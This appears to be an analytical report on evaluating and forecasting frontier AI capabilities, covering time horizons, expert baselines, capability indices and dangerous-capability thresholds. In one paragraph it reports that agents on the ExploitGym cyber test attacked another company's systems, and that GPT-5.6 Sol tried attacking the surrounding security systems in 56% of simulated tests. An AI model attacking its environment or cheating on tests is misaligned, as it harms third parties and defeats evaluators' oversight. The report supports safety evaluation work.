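|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original 170 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original 170 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged set of 228 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original 170 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged set of 228 | 89 days | 17-fold |
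| November 2026 update | Much longer and more open-ended tasks added | About 110 days | 10-fold |

The first five estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Adding 73 tasks and removing 15 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The new set lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, steepening the trend between them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

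The November figure is no faster than the January estimates for the period since 2024, and it fits the most recent models reasonably well. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach 40 hours, a working week, in just over six months, close to when Astra appeared. This steady growth is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in late 2025, though that estimate also drew on unreleased models.

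The update also covers tasks without a clear right answer. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's own researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the inclusion of more creative tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

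Designing a good evaluation is part of AI research, and models have had years of training on the related coding and mathematics. If that training had transferred strongly, at least some of their designs should have been useful. However, METR's result shows only that models fell below a high standard. Telling whether they have improved would require older models' scores on the same task.

METR saw a related weakness earlier, when agents' results dropped substantially once it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. Its software tasks are also cleaner than most real jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score.

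Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence that the company has already crossed it. A model's time horizon alone couldn't show this, because models with the same horizon could speed up research much more at one company than at another.

### When models outscore the experts

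An expert baseline is most useful while models score close to it. When the best models scored around 20% on the VCT, a few points could put them above or below the experts. At 61%, GPT-6.2 Astra could score 30 points lower and still beat the 21.6% baseline. The comparison shows that the model answers these questions better than typical experts, but not whether it is capable enough to be dangerous or how much its ability has changed since the previous model.

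Low expert scores also need careful interpretation, because experts are specialists and a broad test can include questions that few individuals could answer but a team could. A model that outscores the median expert on such a test has wider knowledge but may still lack an expert's practical laboratory skills.

One remedy is to write harder questions, as SecureBio has done with World-Class Biology. This gives scores room to rise until models catch up again, but each new test needs rarer experts to write and check it.

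A second remedy is to take the correct answers from experiments, so that the test can measure ability beyond that of any available expert. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not made public, from experiments in 2025 and 2026, so the model can't have memorized them. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the results support the hypothesis. With only 21 results, the standard error of a success rate is again up to 11 points if each result counts once.

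OpenAI also uses EUREKA-Bench, in which a model invents a computational method for predicting, for example, how stable a protein is. A program measures how accurately the method predicts results that the model has not seen, which requires no judgement. Graders separately judge how novel the method is. Separating the scores prevents a model from earning credit for creativity with an original method that doesn't work, or with a standard method that does.

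To test GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to come up with dangerous biological ideas, OpenAI asked two leading specialists in pandemic science to probe a version without safeguards. They concluded that it was weak at open-ended thinking about threats and struggled to combine known concepts creatively. The 61% on the VCT doesn't measure these abilities. The specialists' assessment is hard to repeat, since two other experts might set a different standard and OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons.

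### Earlier models as baselines

Developers often compare a new model with the one before it. OpenAI, for example, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which already had High cyber capability. Such comparisons measure the change from one model to the next, but not the total effect of reasoning training, because both models have had it.

Small gains can also add up without any single one looking alarming. If six successive models each improve on the one before by four points, the last scores 20 points above the first, but a developer that compared only neighbouring releases would report five minor improvements. Comparing every model with a fixed reference, such as the last model before reasoning training, shows the total gain.

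Old models don't always remain available, though. When METR enlarged its task set, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. Some of the rest were no longer public, and others needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR used its older testing software to run o1-preview, the first public reasoning model, on the new tasks just before the model was withdrawn. Evaluators can no longer run it on new tests.

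A reference model's score can also change with the testing software. On the same tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with METR's older software and 6.0 minutes with the newer version. If an evaluator used the older result for GPT-4o and tested its successor with the newer software, the successor's improvement would look smaller than it was. METR handled this by running five models with both versions and comparing their scores task by task. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with the older version.

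Cheating can also distort the comparison. In the Hugging Face incident, agents taking a cyber test called ExploitGym attacked another company's systems. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from that test to check whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of simulated tests, while Astra never did and still solved some tasks legitimately. If evaluators counted such shortcuts as successes, an older model could look as capable as a successor that doesn't cheat. METR uses automated searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before it publishes a result.

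An evaluator can also use a capability index as a fixed reference, applying the residual method to check whether a domain score is higher than expected.

### Control groups that already use AI

Many safety questions concern how much a model helps people. Evaluators can measure this by giving one group access to the model and comparing it with a control group, but the result depends on what the control group uses. Suppose a task takes 20 hours without AI, 10 with last year's model and 5 with a new one. A trial of the new model would find a fourfold speed-up if the control group had no AI, but only a twofold one if it had the older model.

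METR's pilot study with Fable 5 used the second design, and its result amounts to a speed-up of about 1.8 times over Claude Opus 4.6. This reasonably measures what the newer model added, but it underestimates what AI as a whole adds, because Opus 4.6 was already a capable assistant.

Researchers could multiply the speed-ups measured in successive trials to estimate the total speed-up, as 2 × 2 gives 4 in the first example. The trials would need similar participants and tasks, and their errors would compound. If each true speed-up could be 25% above or below its estimate, the total could be between 2.25 and 6.25.

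Asking the control group to avoid AI creates other problems. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its decision to change its trials with software developers. How much developers expect AI to speed up their work affects which tasks they bring to a trial, and many now run several agents at once.

The choice of tasks can greatly change the measured speed-up. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI makes five of them three times as fast but doesn't help with the rest. AI would cut the total from ten hours to 6.7, a speed-up of 1.5. If the developer leaves out four of the five tasks that AI helps with, to avoid doing them by hand, the remaining six would take 5.3 hours with AI instead of six, and the measured speed-up would be only 1.13.

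When a developer runs several agents at once, it is unclear which time a trial should measure. If an agent works on a task for two hours while the developer does something else, the task takes two hours but perhaps ten minutes of the developer's attention. A trial that records only the time from start to finish could miss most of the benefit.

METR has tried to estimate how much time coding agents save by analysing their transcripts. This avoids having to persuade people to work without AI, but a person or program must still estimate how long the work would have taken without it. A fixed task with a measurable result, as in the Fable 5 pilot, removes the choice of tasks and keeps comparisons between models fair, but one standard task may represent real research poorly.

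The right control group for a biological-risk trial depends on the decision the trial will inform. If a developer wants to know what releasing its model would add to the world, the control group should have the other models and search tools that people can already use. If the threshold concerns the total help a model can give, the control group should have no AI. As public models improve, the first measure can shrink while the second grows, so a framework that doesn't specify the control group could produce either result.

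### Tasks too long to time

Time horizons are based on how long people take to complete tasks, and those times are becoming expensive to obtain. METR times professionals with about five years' experience on average and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. For example, if two people finish in four and nine hours, the geometric mean is six hours.

In METR's January set, only five of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. In the earlier set, six of 14 such tasks had measured times, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16% as METR added longer tasks.

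Timing people on a task costs more when the task is longer or more of them fail. Suppose METR wanted two successful attempts at a 40-hour task, half of all attempts failed after the full 40 hours, and participants earned $100 an hour. Four attempts would cost $16,000, and timing 50 such tasks would cost $800,000. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that GPQA's cost of about $100,000 shocked many academics in 2024. Longer tasks also take longer to time. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 21% while someone works for a month on a single task.

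Intervals are wide when a test has few long tasks and relies on estimated task times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The best estimate was 12 hours, near the top of the test's range, where there were too few difficult tasks to distinguish between strong models.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty in human completion times affects the horizons. Including this uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because when some people fail a task, the times of those who finish it understate its difficulty. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour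 horizon could be 17 or 92 hours.

The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too low by a factor of k, every horizon is too low by the same factor. This shifts the logarithm of every horizon by the same amount, so the slope of the trend, which sets the doubling time, doesn't change.

That protection fails if the error grows with the length of the task. If METR recruited more skilled people for harder tasks, each tenfold rise in recorded time might represent a twelvefold rise for a typical professional. The logarithms would then be too small by about 8%, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months should be about 3.3. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data. The distortion that Fithian found in METR's scale lies well below the horizons of current models, but that analysis also predates the longest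 tasks.

Some evaluators judge models by an employer's standard instead of by how long tasks take humans. Hong did this at Epoch AI, and even the two top models on ECI fell short. This standard doesn't become easier to meet as models improve, and staff can apply it to tasks of any length. But it depends on the judges, who may expect more as they get used to better AI. Anthropic once asked researchers whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. Such a survey covers work that no benchmark includes, but evaluators learn little from it until opinions begin to change.

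Simulations can also test how models handle long projects. In an exercise by Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run a simulated laboratory project on three harmless organisms, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, all without further guidance. The project would take weeks in a real laboratory. The simulation assumed a well-equipped, advanced facility, so a good result wouldn't necessarily carry over to an ordinary laboratory. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

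## Forecasting the next dangerous-capability threshold

Developers need time to build and test strong safeguards, so it helps to know roughly when a model will require them. Forecasters usually place the threshold on a general scale, such as a capability index, and extend the trend of the best models until it reaches the threshold. This assumes that ability in the dangerous domain will keep rising with the index. The assumption is safe if training in one domain improves ability in many others. If developers instead have to train each domain separately, it holds only while they keep training the dangerous domain.

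### From a test score to a date

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 60% on a biology test with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1 per index point. Rearranging the logistic formula gives the index value at which a typical model scores 60%:

θ* = b + ln(P/(1 − P))/a = 170 + 0.405/0.1 ≈ 174.

If the best current model is at 164, the threshold is ten points away. At 8 points a year, the pace Epoch AI found for the period before April 2024, a model would reach it in 15 months. At the later pace of 15 points a year, it would take 8 months. A one-off jump of more than ten points would cross the threshold in a single release. A jump that large has happened before, when o1 scored 15.5 AECI points above GPT-4o.

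The distance to the threshold is as uncertain as the pace of progress. If the developer's models do as well at biology as typical models 6 points higher on the index, the threshold is effectively 4 points away, or about three months at the faster pace. If they do only as well as typical models 6 points lower, it is 16 points away, or about 13 months at the same pace.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses past data to compare six methods of forecasting benchmark scores. Some methods predict the score directly from training computation or release date. Others first predict a general score, such as the first principal component of many benchmarks or a rating based on people's preferences between models, and then use it to predict the benchmark score.

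*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Apollo Research's summary of the same research, applies the two-step approach to tests of software repair, cybersecurity and AI research. It gives a low forecast for agents with a basic set-up and a high one for agents with optimized tools, prompts and supporting software. Threshold forecasts need the same distinction because an attacker may put more work into the set-up than the evaluator did.

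The intermediate step can add errors of its own. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that predicting scores directly from the training budget extrapolated better than the earlier approach. If a developer keeps the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law:

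−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α,

where C is training computation and A and α are fitted constants. If ten times the computation halves the left-hand side, accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, and another tenfold increase takes it to 84%. This works for a fixed training recipe. A curve fitted before a developer introduces reasoning training can't predict how much that training will add.

### The trend before and after Mythos Preview

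Anthropic fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of eight leading Claude models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. In April 2026, it announced two more models nine days apart. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above it, within the trend's error bars.

Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend. If a threshold had been 5 points above the trend line in April, extrapolating the trend would have put the crossing in late August, but Mythos Preview had already passed it.

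A capability threshold concerns the strongest model, not the latest one, so Opus 4.7 does not establish a return to normal. It scored lower than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic noted that it did not advance the frontier. Its place on the trend line shows that the old pace still described Opus models. The nine days between the two models were also far too short to show whether Mythos Preview had sped up Anthropic's research.

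When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also tried fitting lines that change slope at one model. The table adds how long a ten-point gain would take at each slope.

| Change of slope | Points a year before | Points a year after | Time to gain ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (line through Opus 4.6) | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.8 months |
| At Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 months |
| At Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 1.8 months |

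The forecast changes by a factor of five depending on where the trend line bends. The steepest slope comes from the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it mostly reflects a single jump. The middle slope has held up best, since AECI rose by about 29 points a year between October 2025 and October 2026 by dprkay's calculation, though nobody could have known that from two April releases. Anthropic credited the jump to human research but didn't give details that would have helped outsiders judge whether it would happen again.

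SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic called the stronger one a "noticeable improvement", though a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. Staff were already using the stronger model heavily, so a forecast based on release dates would have missed the period when it could first cause harm inside the company.

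Outsiders also can't easily place a threshold on Anthropic's scale (AECI). According to an online profile of Epoch AI, Anthropic adapted the public index (ECI) using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal and public data, so a threshold at 174 on ECI might be at a different value on AECI.

### Pretraining loss as an early signal

A developer can measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it gives earlier warning than the finished model's scores. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers use pretraining loss, along with other measurements, to compare their models and set shared limits. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specified milestone.

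Pachocki expresses loss as log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that number, and is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the levels he links to particular models or abilities.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
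| 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative capabilities expected |

A model at 0.76 is 0.06 to 0.08 below the threshold. When it gets there depends almost entirely on whether the pace since February 2026 continues. At that pace, 0.156 a year, it would take five or six months. At the slower pace that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's losses, 0.022 a year, it would take about three years.

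Even a good forecast of the loss wouldn't show which abilities to expect. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI linked a loss of 0.76 to mathematics only after seeing the results, which may also have depended on the model's later training. A loss of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore a reasonable range for more careful testing, but not a threshold for any particular danger.

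Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit because loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, such as those between GPT-4o and o3. As Lorica summarizes the reply, a limit would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also spend the wait finding better ways to train.

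If Ivanov's figures for open-weight models also apply to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. A threshold ten points away would then take 17 months to reach instead of nine.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support limiting pre-training loss but think other measures are needed too. They consider it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

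A developer could game a capability measure based on perplexity. For example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would find it harder to judge a new training objective or an unusual way of splitting text into tokens.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that developers could keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit stops them from using. If a company then broke the limit, or regulators relaxed it, its models could catch up very quickly. A forecaster who extended the slow trend seen under the limit would miss that jump.

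Developers could get a fuller early signal by tracking loss together with the compute used for reinforcement learning and the test scores of partly trained models. A quick rise in scores during reinforcement learning would then serve as a warning even if loss stayed flat.

### Limits on the growth of reinforcement learning

Extending the recent trend also assumes that developers can keep expanding reinforcement learning as fast as they have so far. Early increases added little to total training computation because reinforcement learning was a small share of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of training computation, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. At a share of 10%, the same increase nearly doubles the total, and at 50% it makes the total 5.5 times as large.

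After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total compute budget. If the budget grew fourfold a year, each further tenfold increase would take about 20 months. Progress that depends on such increases should slow down.

Reinforcement learning also extracts little information from each hour of computation. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that it extracts 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less than pretraining. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, but a pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt, even if the attempt runs to thousands of tokens. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

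The expected slowdown had not appeared in METR's data by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The argument could still hold, because OpenAI's pretraining was improving unusually fast in 2026 and could have made up for weaker gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can also get more from each attempt by choosing better problems or giving partial credit. A forecast should therefore include a return to the slower pace as one possibility. In the biology example, a pace of 8 points a year would put the threshold 15 months away.

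### Forecasts compared with work inside AI companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two estimates of how long a task AI can complete with 80% success. One is a METR-style time horizon calculated from a model's ECI score. The other comes from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. For matching models, the ECI-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

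The gap was even larger for the leading models. Naam's index-based estimate for September 1, 2026 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If internal horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach any given length about 18 months later than the index-based forecast predicts. The delay could be longer, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

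OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how often coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

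The choice of success rate matters, as a rough calculation from these figures shows. The calculation takes the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fits METR's S-shaped curve through the two points for each month. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The estimate is crude because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the measured range, but they are close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's comparison.

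Slow growth at 80% may also reflect tasks that no agent could finish, for example because the instructions omit something essential. Naam's article responds to this objection, among others. Impossible tasks can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. If β, the steepness in METR's formula, is 1, that cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If 20% of tasks are impossible, no model can reach 80% at any length.

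OpenAI's comparison over time has other weaknesses. It used an updated method, and OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which work they gave to agents. If they assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, success rates would rise more slowly than ability. METR's task set doesn't change in response to a new model, so it is better for comparing models but less representative of everyday work.

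Success also varied widely by kind of work in the internal data. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A single horizon would not describe an agent's ability at both kinds of task, even though both are part of AI development.

Naam's critique matters more for some thresholds than others. An automated researcher that fails half the time may need constant supervision, so the relevant measure is the time horizon at 80% reliability or higher. An attacker can often try again and check automatically whether an exploit works, so a low success rate per attempt may be enough. Low reliability on everyday research is therefore a poor reason to expect a cybersecurity threshold to be crossed later.

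### Several abilities and changing definitions

If a threshold requires several abilities at once, a model reaches it only when the slowest one to develop is good enough. Suppose three abilities each have a 50% chance of reaching the required level within a year. The chance that all three do is 50% if they always rise together, but 12.5% if they develop independently.

The opposite happens when any one ability is enough, because the chance that at least one of three independent abilities arrives within the year is 87.5%. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability, which Astra met in September, can similarly be satisfied in either of two ways. Even when each ability's own trend stays the same, transfer makes the abilities more likely to arrive together, which brings forward thresholds that require all of them and delays those that require only one.

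For some abilities, forecasters have no trend to extend. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A score of zero could mean that models are close to success or far from it. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review sees the central question as how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. Forecasters need to answer that question to predict full research automation.

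Forecasts of automated AI research vary widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| What the forecast extends | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
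| Researchers' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
| The added research speed from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A fuller model that matches METR's estimate of current acceleration | February 2027 |

The dates are more than a year apart. Most are in 2027, but they aren't independent, because several rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on Anthropic's own data. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. The group now thinks METR's findings imply a speed-up of about that size.

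OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's goal for an automated AI researcher. That system would work under human supervision, so reaching the goal would not show that OpenAI had built a superhuman AI researcher.

Threshold definitions can also change while a forecast is open. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. New versions of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on April 29, May 26 and July 8 (Anthropic, 2026). A forecast made in early April might therefore refer to a threshold that has since changed.

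Anthropic may have good reasons to revise a threshold, since a definition that seemed clear can turn out to be hard to test. But a developer could delay crossing a threshold by rewording it as its models get close. A forecast should name the policy version it refers to. When the definition changes, the developer can test the same model against both versions to see whether a different result comes from the model or the wording.

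Evaluators may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when the threshold's wording stays the same. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If reviewers with access to private data can't settle whether a crossing has happened, a forecast that gives an exact date for it is too precise.

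### Earlier tests, buffers and ranges

Some developers set out in their safety frameworks how and when they will test their models, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If a developer tests only finished models, a model can jump past a threshold before the developer has any warning. Testing during training lets the developer see the jump in smaller steps. If a gain of 15.5 index points built up evenly over a training run, ten evenly spaced tests would each show a rise of about 1.5 points.

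Some abilities appear suddenly. In Sun and colleagues' robot-puzzle experiment, for example, the model almost never succeeded for hundreds of training steps, and then its success rate rose sharply. Tests that give credit for partial progress may catch such a change earlier than tests that count only complete successes. Anthropic says one limitation of its risk assessment is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

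Evaluators should give the partly trained model suitable tools and several attempts, because a basic set-up can hide what it can do. They should also test it before staff use it widely, since an internal model can cause harm before public release.

A developer can also act before its models reach the threshold, leaving a buffer large enough to cover expected growth until the next test, a possible jump and measurement error. At 15 points a year, with a test every three months, expected growth is 3.75 points. A jump like Mythos Preview's adds 5.8, and an error margin of 3.5 points, about half the width of Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, brings the total to about 13.

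In the biology example, the best model is ten points from the threshold, so it is already inside the buffer. The developer should start preparing safeguards now, even though the trend suggests that no model will cross the threshold for another eight months. Covering a jump as large as the one from GPT-4o to o1 would require a buffer of almost 23 points, and the developer might then have to put costly safeguards on models that are far from dangerous. More frequent tests during training would allow a smaller buffer, if the developer is prepared to pause the run when a score rises unexpectedly.

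Forecasters should also give a range of dates. If the biology threshold is 5 to 15 points away and progress is 8 to 15 points a year, the crossing could come in 4 to 22 months. Jumps make an early crossing more likely. If the developer plans four releases over the next eight months, and each has an independent 10% chance of a jump that would cross the threshold, the chance of at least one such jump is 34%.

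Developers can check whether their ranges are wide enough by recording each forecast, along with the exact threshold and the planned tests, and comparing it with what happens. If only half of a developer's 80% ranges contain the actual date, the developer should widen its ranges and enlarge its buffer.
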